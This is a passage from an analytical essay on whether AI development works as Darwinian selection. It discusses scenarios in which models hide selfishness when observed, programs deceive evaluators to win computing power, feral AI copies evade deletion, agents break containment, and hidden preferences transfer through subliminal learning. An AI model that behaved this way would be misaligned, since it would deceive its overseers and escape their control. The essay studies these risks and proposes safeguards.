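They consider directedness the most important dimension, and their case is much better there. Directedness is not among the eight dimensions Dennett lists in his review of Godfrey-Smith's book. But according to Boudry and Friederich, Dennett introduced something like it in 2017, when he used the framework to compare random with directed search and bottom-up with top-down design.

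Selection directed by people can be as powerful as blind selection. Dog breeding, for example, scores well on fidelity, variation and smoothness, and breeders have used it to produce large changes in a short time. So if AI development is "less Darwinian" because people direct it, that is a reason to expect different results, but not weak selection.

### Does culture become less Darwinian?

Godfrey-Smith calls a population's movement away from the paradigm corner "de-Darwinizing," and a population can also move back toward it. The distant ancestors of human body cells lived alone and competed with each other. Inside a body, cells mostly stopped competing, though cancer cells have started again.

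Dennett thought that human culture had de-Darwinized in a similar way. In *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, his remarks on a 2014 workshop in Santa Fe, he argued that early humans benefited from tools and customs they didn't understand. People only gradually became critical, foresighted users of them. Today many people try to redesign everything around them, and some major cultural changes come from concentrated research and development.

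Blackmore disagreed at the same workshop. She thought technology was making culture more Darwinian, because machines copy more accurately than people do and automated search and evaluation were taking over from human designers. AI development has since become somewhat closer to what she described. Drexler (2025) notes in *The Resource Frame* that AI systems increasingly help design and evaluate other AI systems and generate their training data.

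Richerson, one of the founders of gene-culture theory, objected that Silicon Valley is a "Darwinian pressure cooker" in which engineers look for small improvements to existing designs, entrepreneurs recombine them into products, and ruthlessly competitive markets select among the products. Dennett replied that this is what Darwin called methodical selection, in which a breeder deliberately works toward a goal. Darwin distinguished it from natural selection and from "unconscious" selection, in which people favor some animals or plants without intending to change the breed.

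Unconscious selection complicates the design objection. The selection isn't fully blind, because people do the choosing, but nobody plans the result. The workshop's participants agreed that human culture does not advance mainly through individual insight, and that people rely on many institutions whose design nobody fully understands. If the same is true of AI companies, people could have made every decision without foreseeing the combined result.

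Boudry and Friederich go further than Dennett and expect blind selection to keep becoming less important. Humans and their livestock already make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals, so people now influence the reproduction of most large animals. Boudry and Friederich suggest that an AI far more intelligent than humans would plan its own improvement instead of leaving it to a "bumbling" process. They call these ideas tentative and speculative.

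Even if Boudry and Friederich are right, their argument is not reassuring. An AI that planned its own successors would choose them by its own standards, as a breeder does, and those standards might be bad for people. Boudry and Friederich accept that such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously, but say that blind selection would not be the main problem.

### Drexler on what AI selection preserves

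Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, independently reached conclusions much like Boudry and Friederich's. He published his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* in November 2025, then renamed and substantially revised it two months later. He argues that people wrongly picture AI as a creature with drives of its own because evolution produced every other intelligence they have met. He thinks it is better to picture AI as a resource, a pool of abilities that people can organize as they choose.

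He argues that selection keeps different things in nature and in AI development. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that fails to stay alive contributes nothing further. Every mental ability that animals have must therefore have been compatible with survival and reproduction. In AI development, selection acts on a model's weights, general design, training data and training procedures. Developers keep whatever performs its task well, and the survival of any particular system is not a goal of training.

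Drexler points out other differences. A useless intermediate version of a model still provides information that improves the next adjustment, whereas a failed organism passes nothing on. Designs also spread between unrelated AI projects through published research, whereas bats cannot inherit birds' wings. Many AI products combine dozens of models that run briefly for a single task, so it can be unclear what would count as an individual that wants to survive.

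Drexler grants that AI systems can pursue goals. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce behavior driven by those desires when the context calls for it. He considers such learned patterns easier to change than the drives of an animal, whose whole makeup evolved around survival. He also grants that some training methods or designs could give a system lasting goals.

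That concession weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity. They said that an AI must already be selfish before it would hide its selfishness from its developers. But an AI could first learn selfish behavior from human writing, without any Darwinian process. If developers then removed only the openly selfish models, natural selection could help preserve selfishness by favoring selfish models that behaved well when observed. How likely this is depends on how well developers can test their models.

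Drexler's description also fits training better than it fits the market. During training, nothing depends on whether a model lasts. After release, whole systems do succeed or fail. A company may keep a model on sale for years or discontinue it within months, and a product that customers find hard to give up has an advantage.

Drexler himself worries about selection for pleasing people. He cites social media algorithms, which companies selected to hold people's attention. The algorithms did so, and in his view they caused addiction and polarization. These algorithms have no drive to survive. The flattering chatbots described earlier would be another case, because their breeders also got what they selected for.

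He claims that the burden of proof lies with those who fear AI drives. He says they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some safe designs exist. This asks too much of the other side, because Hendrycks claims only that competition makes dangerous systems likely. The existence of a safe design doesn't refute this unless companies have reasons to use it.

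### What the objection defeats

Boudry, Friederich and Drexler don't dispute that selection is at work in AI development, and Drexler says that selection pressures on AI are real and consequential. Replying to Hendrycks that "AI is designed, so it doesn't evolve" is a mistake these critics avoid.

This objection defeats the general inference from selection to selfishness. Anyone who predicts selfish AI has to say who or what would be selecting, and why selfish systems would do better by that standard. For example, developers might unintentionally favor harmful traits because of flawed tests or commercial pressure, or AI systems might begin to reproduce outside human control.

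If AI systems came under blind selection, Boudry and Friederich would agree with Hendrycks. They borrow an illustration from Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. It walls off a robot factory and the surrounding jungle, and millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners print copies of themselves, and over time the robots become smarter and deadlier. People designed this arrangement, but nobody chooses which robots reproduce, so a designed process can still select blindly.

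### How near is feral AI?

Both sides of the debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* agree that feral AI would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Boudry's letter to the journal condensed his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which examines the evidence Müller and colleagues gave that the danger is near.

One example from Müller and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Since the agents also get better at modifying code, the process can improve itself. Müller and colleagues think it is getting closer to their ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests and success on them largely determines which agents are picked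 for modification.

People do set the test that agents must pass, but a program can apply it to thousands of variants without anyone looking at how they passed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is domesticated in the sense that people can change the test or stop the process. It would no longer be domesticated if its agents could obtain computers and copy themselves without passing the test.

#### Many breeders

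Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single authority that controls copying. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and pass it on. Hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

Boudry answers that most domestication also happened without central direction. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate and often unconscious decisions. He adds that when breeders want different things, their animals evolve in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on selfishness.

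The answer shows that having many selectors is not the same as blind selection. It is less convincing as a reason to expect variety. Dog breeds diverged because people wanted dogs for different purposes, such as hunting, herding and keeping the rich company. If most people who modify a model want the same thing, such as an agent that never refuses a request, their separate choices could all favor the same behavior.

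#### Intelligence and control

A harder objection is that people select AI for a different kind of trait than they selected for in animals and crops. According to Müller and colleagues, farmers selected for traits that didn't make animals and crops harder to control, such as coat color or the size of an ear of corn. Developers select AI for intelligence, but humans stay in control because of their advantage in intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says more cautiously that selection for cognitive capacity "may erode control."

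Boudry replies that chess computers have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than before. In his view, greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance. Somebody would have to program the desire, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can have skill without ambition, but they are weak evidence about general-purpose agents because they can do nothing except choose moves. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

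#### Precaution and its costs

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that when some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a public answer to their reply, Boudry objects that people who apply the precautionary principle consider the risks of a technology but neglect the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from burning fossil fuels. He also cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

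These examples count against the rule of preparing for the worst. They count less against the version of the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues quote from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which recommends only cost-effective measures and so already requires some attention to costs. Boudry also accepts that a principle reserved for catastrophic and irreversible risks may be reasonable, and he supports the central measure Müller and colleagues want, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The dispute over precaution therefore matters mostly for broader rules, such as limits on evolutionary methods in laboratories. Nobody in the exchange has estimated the costs of those rules.

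Tests in which AI systems copied themselves do not show how near feral AI is, although Müller and colleagues cite them as a sign that the threat is imminent. To become feral, the copies would have to keep reproducing after people tried to remove them. The tests remove one reason for thinking this impossible, but they do not show whether AI systems could complete the other steps.

A reader who commented on Boudry's answer argued that the July attack on Hugging Face collapsed the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of the environment meant to contain them. The attack was a serious failure to control what the agents did, but OpenAI had launched them, and a dog that escapes and bites a neighbor is still domesticated. The incident is more relevant as a warning about containment, because agents that can break out of a closed environment have overcome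 one of the obstacles to reproducing on their own.

#### If some AI did escape

Boudry thinks AI will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He also accepts that it would be hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues had compared imperfect containment to antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive to multiply.

Suppose there are a million feral copies of a program, and 1 percent of them are good at hiding. A cleanup deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hiders, leaving 9,900 ordinary copies and 5,000 hiders. The hiders' share has risen from 1 percent to about 34 percent. A second cleanup of the same kind leaves only about 2,600 copies, but about 96 percent of them are hiders.

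Boudry nonetheless expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in such a race for decades, and neither side has won, even though some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks people will use domesticated AI to hunt down feral AI.

Boudry himself mentions an exception. Human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction because those animals had never faced such an intelligent opponent. He answers that feral AI would face other AI as well as humans. His optimism therefore depends on domesticated systems being at least roughly as capable as the escaped ones and reliably doing what people ask.

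Another reader observed that an escaped AI would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors spent so long under human selection. A feral AI would similarly start out with the traits its developers had given it. Unless someone had built the AI as a weapon, those traits would offer some protection at first. How long the protection lasted would depend on how quickly the copies reproduced and changed.

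Boudry also objected to the comparison between AI and COVID-19, because blind selection had shaped the virus's lineage for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant only that scientists had known the routes by which such a disease could arise. Boudry doubted even this, writing that before 2020 many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most likely source of the next pandemic. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI will cause trouble. If he is right, that is a reason to control self-replication in general instead of waiting to identify the dangerous kinds.

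### Asking whether a system can become a lineage

In a letter published in the same journal eight days after Müller and colleagues' reply, Rana and Singh propose a way for regulators to apply the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution. Regulators now mostly ask what a system is for and how capable it is. Rana and Singh suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" that would also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

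They list five properties to check:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person's help.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models.
4. Something rewards some variants over others, whether that is a benchmark, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
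5. The system can affect the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The second to fourth properties are versions of Lewontin's conditions, and the first and fifth concern whether people remain in control. Ordinary chatbots already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh think the matter is becoming urgent because of recent work on an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. Such an agent can acquire and keep new traits between official releases, when perhaps no one is assessing it.

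They want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models as well as weights. They would also allow a system to be released only under fixed conditions. The agent must not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, every variant must carry a digital signature that lets the developer revoke it, and the developer must show in tests planned beforehand that people can shut the system down.

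These conditions would make the dispute about nearness easier to settle, because investigators could check whether a given agent had ever rented a computer on its own. Despite the letter's title, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. Epidemiologists use the average number of new infections that each infection causes, and a similar measure might work for agents. It would be the average number of further copies each copy starts before someone shuts it down. A feral population would die out if this average stayed below one and grow if it stayed above one.

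Measuring that number would require finding the copies. The records and signatures would work best for companies that cooperate and worst for the people Müller and colleagues had in mind, who download a model, change it and pass it on without telling anyone.

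## The objection that too little is inherited between AI generations

A system can form a lineage only if its later versions resemble its earlier ones, and some writers doubt that today's AI systems meet this condition. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that heritable variation is "not naturally present in modern AI systems." A single model produces no variants of itself, and developers who train many models toward the same goal tend to get similar results. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes systems like today's language models as having "persistence without descent." Developers change a model over time by retraining and updating it, but the model has no offspring.

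People who raise this objection often conflate two claims. One is that inheritance is weak, meaning that a new model barely resembles the one before it, so whatever made the old model successful soon disappears. The other is that developers are in control because they decide which traits carry over. These claims are in tension, because a developer who deliberately keeps a trait makes the new model resemble the old one, which strengthens inheritance.

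### Two ways to cancel selection

The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to support his case, helps to keep the claims apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

As before, z is a model's score on a trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, and its covariance equals the average of wz minus w̄z̄. The second, the transmission term, measures how much successors' scores differ from their parents'. Parents with more successors count for more, and those with none don't count.

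Suppose four models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for flattery. Developers build no successors from the lowest scorer, one from each of the middle two, and two from the highest. The last three columns give the successors' scores under different assumptions.

| Parent's score | Successors | Perfect inheritance | Heritability of 0.2 | Perfect inheritance, then a correction of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
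| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4, 4 | 2.8, 2.8 | 3.25, 3.25 |
| Average: 2.5 | Average: 1 | Average: 3.25 | Average: 2.65 | Average: 2.5 |

Multiplying each score by its number of successors gives 0, 2, 3 and 8, which average 3.25. Subtracting the mean number of successors (1) times the mean score (2.5) leaves a covariance of 0.75. If successors match their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the average score rises from 2.5 to 3.25.

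With a heritability of 0.2, successors keep a fifth of their parents' distance from the average. The top model is 1.5 points above average, but its successors are only 0.3 points above average. The transmission term is −0.6, so the average rises by 0.15.

In the last column, successors inherit flattery perfectly, but a developer then trains 0.75 points of it out of each one. The transmission term is −0.75 and the average doesn't move. Selection is still as strong as before, and its effect will show as soon as the developer stops. The models now score 1.25, 2.25, 3.25 and 3.25. If the lowest again leaves no successors, the next leaves one and the top two leave three between them, the average will climb to 3 without further training. If the developer subtracts another 0.75, it will fall to 2.25. A developer who wants to hold a trait steady therefore has to measure it in every generation.

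#### Small gains can add up or stall

Weak inheritance slows selection, but whether it stops selection depends on what successors fall back toward. In the example with a heritability of 0.2, they fall back toward their parents' average. If that average moves and developers keep supplying new variation, the gains can accumulate. Ten generations with the same selection pressure would raise flattery from 2.5 to 4 points.

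Successors might instead fall back toward a fixed value, such as the amount of flattery that any model learns from ordinary human writing. If that value is 2.5, each generation keeps only a fifth of everything gained, and the average never rises above about 2.69. This is how cultural attraction appears in the Price equation. To argue that weak inheritance prevents AI evolution, critics therefore have to show that new models return to the same starting point each time, not merely that they differ a lot from their parents.

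### What models pass on now

A new model can inherit traits when developers reuse an older model's weights, train it on the older model's output, or train it on text that people and machines have written about AI. These channels differ in how much they transmit and in how easily developers can see what is transmitted.

#### Reused weights

The Hugging Face family trees are the largest body of evidence on what happens when developers start from an existing model's weights. Laufer and colleagues found that the child model had a different license from its parent in about 15 percent of 320,065 recorded cases of inheritance, and a different main task, such as generating text or classifying images, in 23 percent. Most children therefore kept their parents' license and task, although these rates of change would be very high for a biological gene.

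The changes also had a clear direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licenses in a sequence and found that 84 percent of changes went from an earlier license to a later one. If the changes had been random, no sequence would have matched much more than half of them. For tasks, 95 percent of changes followed a single sequence.

Directed change explains why models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If two developers each start from a parent model with 20 traits and change four at random, their models will usually differ from each other in about seven traits. If both developers make the same four changes, their models will be identical, but each will differ from the parent in four traits.

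The developers making these changes are often not the ones who built the original model, so this is weaker evidence for developer control than it seems. A company can decide what goes into the model it publishes but not what other developers keep when they modify it. The license for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. When developers of descendant models changed this license, they most often chose permissive ones that have no such rule. They also wrote less documentation, with a child model's description on average about half as long as its parent's.

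*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about 3.02 million recorded links between Hugging Face models to study how families of language models come to include models that handle images as well as text. It calculates separate rates for fine-tuning, merging and other ways of deriving one model from another. A founder effect occurs when a trait becomes common because an early member of a population had it and happened to leave many descendants. The trait must be inherited, but it needn't give any advantage.

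The main weakness of this evidence is that licenses and tasks are labels that people or software enter on a web page. About 30 percent of derived models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation, so some of the resemblance between relatives may come from shared templates. Labels also don't show whether a derived model inherits its parent's tendency to flatter or deceive. The earlier finding that attacks built against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants is more relevant because it concerns what the models do.

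#### Training on another model's output

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. If the teacher opens its answers with praise, the student will probably learn to do so too. The developer can read the training examples and remove the praise, so traits that are visible in the text remain at least partly under the developer's control.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preference from data that never mentioned it, but only when the two shared a base model. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models to find out when the effect occurs.

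Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it sometimes chose cats when asked for its favorite animal.

Nief and colleagues found that this depended on a cheap and common method of fine-tuning called LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. LoRA freezes the original table of weights, W₀, and learns a small addition to it:

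W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

B and A are two much thinner tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and r, the rank, limits how complicated the addition can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

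The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, 8.9 percent of one student's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning at rank 32, 50.4 percent did with the standard prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, and 12.9 percent did without it. Switching off the LoRA addition only where the model processed the word "Qwen" could also weaken or remove the effect. The student had apparently learned to prefer wolves when a particular cue was present.

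Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior. That is convincing for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results too.

These experiments support the claim that inheritance is weak, at least through this channel, because small changes to the training or the prompt can remove the inherited trait. But they also count against the idea that developers have complete control over what is inherited, because a developer who checked every training example would have seen only numbers.

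#### Text about AI

A model can also learn from what people and earlier models have written about AI. Some of the Reddit users who posted their chatbots' manifestos hoped that later models would be trained on them. This is separate from spreading a persona by pasting a prompt into a chat. Developers choose which collections of text to train on, but they can't read everything in them, and text from one company's chatbot can end up in another company's training data.

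This channel can change a whole population even if no new model has an identifiable parent. Suppose the four models from the earlier example publish text in proportion to the number of successors each had there, so the lowest scorer contributes nothing and the highest contributes half. Developers then train four new models on the combined text, and each learns the average amount of flattery in it. All four will score 3.25, so the average rises as much as it did with perfect inheritance.

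The new models are also identical, so selection cannot act until something makes them differ. Pooled text can pass on a trait very effectively while destroying the variation that further evolution needs. If every company trains on much the same web pages, one would expect occasional shifts that affect all models at once, followed by little competition between variants.

It is hard to show that this has happened in a real case, because a common cause, such as training on users' ratings, could produce the same flattery. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their training text about AI or by AI. As with prompts, they would also have to check that different texts produce correspondingly different models.

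### When AI systems design their successors

Developer control would weaken if AI systems began to design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which each AI proposes new programs and humans decide how much computing power to give them. In Price equation terms, humans control selection and the AI systems control how successors differ from their parents, whereas today humans control much of both.

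In biology, mutations are mostly small, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. Harris thinks an AI might have little in common with the successor it designs, and that a line of programs will almost never return to an earlier design. He therefore represents the possible designs as an endless tree. Each program is a point on the tree, with branches to the programs it might propose, and each branch has a probability. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give to its successors.

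#### Why fitness need not rise

The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved a version of the idea that evolution makes a population fitter over time. In his version, which assumes no mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. The four models with 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors have an average fitness of 1 and a variance of 0.5. If every successor is exactly as fit as its parent, the next generation's average will be 1.5.

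Fisher's result doesn't apply to Harris's tree, because successors can differ greatly from their parents. If the tree has a single branch, on which every program designs one successor slightly worse than itself, fitness will decline forever because there is never a better variant to select. Harris grants that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline might sometimes be a step toward a better design.

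Even in ordinary biology, the fittest variant can lose if its offspring rarely inherit its high fitness. Harris describes a type that reproduces very quickly but only if its genes are exactly right, so most of its mutated offspring do badly. A type that reproduces more slowly, but whose offspring do nearly as well after a mutation, can displace it. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

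#### The lineage exponent

Harris measures long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the size of the population descended from it after s generations. The lineage exponent is the value that the growth factor per generation approaches as s becomes very large:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After the first generation, A's line stays the same size and B's doubles each generation. By the tenth generation, A's line has 3 units and B's has 512, so B's descendants take over even though A was three times as fit at the start.

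Harris proves that if one of two competing lines has a higher exponent, it will take over, and the other's share of the population will shrink toward zero. In some trees the growth factor never settles, so he compares its long-run upper and lower limits. He also proves that a descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line already includes everything the descendant will produce.

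An AI system's current popularity could therefore be a poor guide to its evolutionary future. A model is like program A if it wins many customers but its successors lose its good qualities. An assessor would have to examine several generations to notice this.

#### What locking adds

Fitness will rise reliably if programs meet a condition Harris calls locking: every program must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness will approach the highest that any program in the tree can reach.

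Locking works because it preserves good designs. If a program's other successors are all worse, its locked copies remain, and the fittest locked lines eventually outgrow everything else. A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness even with locking.

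Selection could preserve the best AI design even if successors resembled their parents little on average, which is one of the best answers to the claim that AI inheritance is too weak. For example, 95 percent of successors might have almost nothing in common with their parents, while the other 5 percent are exact copies that keep copying themselves. Software, unlike animals, is easy to copy exactly. But the copies would still need computing power, and companies often retire old models. Harris's condition fails if nobody runs the saved copies or if people stop rewarding them as they did before.

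#### Capability and deception

Harris also considers what happens if an AI gets more computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deception, which programs inherit independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions rise to their highest reachable values. If capability can add at most 5 units of fitness and deception at most 2, only programs with the maximum of both reach 7, and the population converges on them.

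The result depends on the assumption that deception is rewarded, so it does not show that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught most deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, deception would reduce fitness and the conclusion would reverse. The result also depends on the assumption of independence, but a program that puts effort into misleading evaluators might have less left for real work.

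Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the tests were meant to measure, but they would gain nothing from fooling a human evaluator. He calls this conclusion provisional. His model leaves out communication between AI systems, their responses to what humans do, and any merging of designs. The last omission matters because developers already merge weights and borrow from competitors, which can join two branches that his tree keeps apart.

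### Inheriting what a system has learned

Harris's model concerns where evolution leads in the long run. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao compare how fast populations adapt. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and conditions that nobody controls determine which one succeeds.

Imagine birds that can nest on high or low ground. Only high nests produce chicks in wet years, and only low nests in dry ones. If 60 percent of years are wet, a line of birds will grow fastest if 60 percent of its members nest high. A line that always nested high would die out in the first dry year. With p as the share of wet years and f as the share of birds that nest high, the growth a line loses in an average year is:

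R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

This loss, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is zero when f equals p. They suppose that the share of favorable years permanently rises from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the old way. They calculate how many generations the population takes to reduce its regret to 1 percent of the starting value.

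Under Darwinian evolution in the model, individuals can't change the behavior they inherit, so the population adapts only as the rare, better-suited line replaces the common one, which takes about 145 generations. If no individual had the better-suited behavior at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation.

In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Each generation closes 10 percent of the remaining gap between its behavior and the best behavior, so the population needs about 22 generations to close 90 percent of the original gap. The starting number of well-suited individuals hardly matters, since the others can improve without being replaced.

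With agent-directed evolution, an agent also creates variants of its own behavior and keeps the best before learning begins. In the main example, each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. One variant per generation reduces the time to 6.2 generations, and ten reduce it to 3.9. The agent can decide how many variants to try, so it has some control over how fast it evolves.

With these numbers, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run than Darwinian evolution only if inherited learning closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap in each generation. If individuals learned enough to close half the gap but passed on only a tenth of that improvement, each generation would close 5 percent, and Darwinian selection would be faster in the long run. So if the claim of weak inheritance is right, it also undermines the fear that AI will evolve unusually fast by passing on what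 it learns.

Developers who continue training from existing weights can pass on nearly everything a model has learned, while those who start from scratch lose what is in the weights but may keep the data and methods that produced it. The same company could therefore be close to either end of Lo and Zhao's range, depending on how it builds its next release.

#### Learning the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then moves steadily toward the wrong behavior, and trying more variants gets it there faster. By the evaluator's measure, the agent keeps improving. The population can still recover if some line has kept the right behavior, because that line will eventually outgrow the others.

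Recovery can be very slow if the target is only slightly wrong. If the best share is 60 percent but the evaluator rewards 55 percent, the formula above gives the line with the right behavior an advantage of about 0.005 per generation over a line at 55 percent. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. Without the evaluator's influence, it would be competing with a line still at 40 percent, where its advantage is 0.081, and would need about 114 generations.

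Strong inheritance makes the mistake last. If each generation started afresh, it would have to relearn the wrong behavior, and a corrected evaluator could steer it elsewhere at once. This process is less smooth in reality than in the model, where every variant moves toward the target and behavior is a single number. Real training can produce changes that nobody aimed for, including harmful ones.

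### Inheritance supplied from outside

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that things can evolve without being able to reproduce by themselves. Something outside the population can supply variation, reproduction and inheritance, much as scaffolding holds up a building that can't yet stand alone. If this is right, the objection that language models have no offspring is not decisive.

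He illustrates this with microbes in a pond. Cells that need oxygen grow as a mat around a reed at the surface. The reeds are far enough apart to keep the mats separate, and each mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat may then drift to the empty reed and start a new mat like the one they came from. The cells have no special ability to make mats reproduce, but the mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, in large part because of how the reeds are spaced.

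#### The red and green bacteria

Rainey also reports an experiment in which the scaffold was a plastic plate. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which look yellow when mixed. The green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and started a new community from each sample.

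After 35 rounds, the selected communities were still yellow. When the researchers instead chose communities at random, green cells took over every one. Selection among communities had therefore overcome selection among cells, even though new communities did not reliably resemble their parents at the start. A sample of 100 cells could easily contain too much of one color, and the bacteria had no way to correct the imbalance.

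Rainey expects inheritance in such a population to improve. Suppose only one in ten new communities has the right color. If a mutation makes red cells interact with green ones in a way that raises this to half, communities with that mutation will spread. In theoretical models of this process, offspring continued to resemble their parents even after the outside support was gone. Selection can therefore produce heritability as well as depend on it.

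#### From bacteria to AI

AI companies already supply some of the conditions for selection from outside the models. Engineers copy data, code and sometimes weights into the next model, and their decisions about what to build on determine which models have successors. Selection in the minimal sense can therefore occur without any model reproducing itself. The missing variation can also come from outside. Kruijssen proposes adding random changes to the parameters of a group of models so that some will suit new conditions. In simulations with simple prediction tasks, the altered group contained the best model after about 80 percent of changes in conditions.

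Rainey's argument answers the claim that AI systems cannot evolve because they don't reproduce, but it leaves developers largely in control. The researchers selected for yellow communities and got them. In the comparison, where they stopped selecting for color, the faster-growing green cells took over. Developers likewise have to keep selecting for what they want, and if they stop, whatever spreads more easily may take over.

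Rainey accepts that AI devices are not Darwinian by themselves, since they don't reproduce. In his example of scaffolding with AI, a law requires every child to receive a device containing a copy of what a parent's AI has learned about that parent. People who benefited from their AI might have more children, and those children would inherit both their genes and a version of the AI. Selection could then act on the person and the AI together. Families already do a little of this when they hand down phones and subscriptions.

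One could say the same of a hammer passed from parent to child. Rainey replies that a hammer can hardly respond to its owner, whereas an AI can learn from a person and immediately change what that person does. This makes strong mutual dependence more plausible, but human generations are long. A device would also have to affect how many children people have, and enough of its contents would have to survive decades of updates.

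Companies could provide a faster route. They compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could change this. If a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new business and hire people to work with it. The new company might resemble its parent much more closely than an ordinary start-up resembles the founder's former employer. Franchises already do something similar with their manuals. Competition would favor the companies whose systems produced the most successful copies, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the system's routines. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, but it doesn't require a language model to reproduce by itself.

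## Whether developers can select for traits they did not intend

Rainey's colleagues selected for yellow communities of bacteria and got yellow communities. Boudry and Friederich assume that developers will have similar success in weeding out selfish AI, and critics who say that developers control what each model inherits assume much the same. Both objections are weaker if selectors often end up with traits they didn't choose. This has happened to animal breeders and to at least one AI company.

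### Selection without a plan

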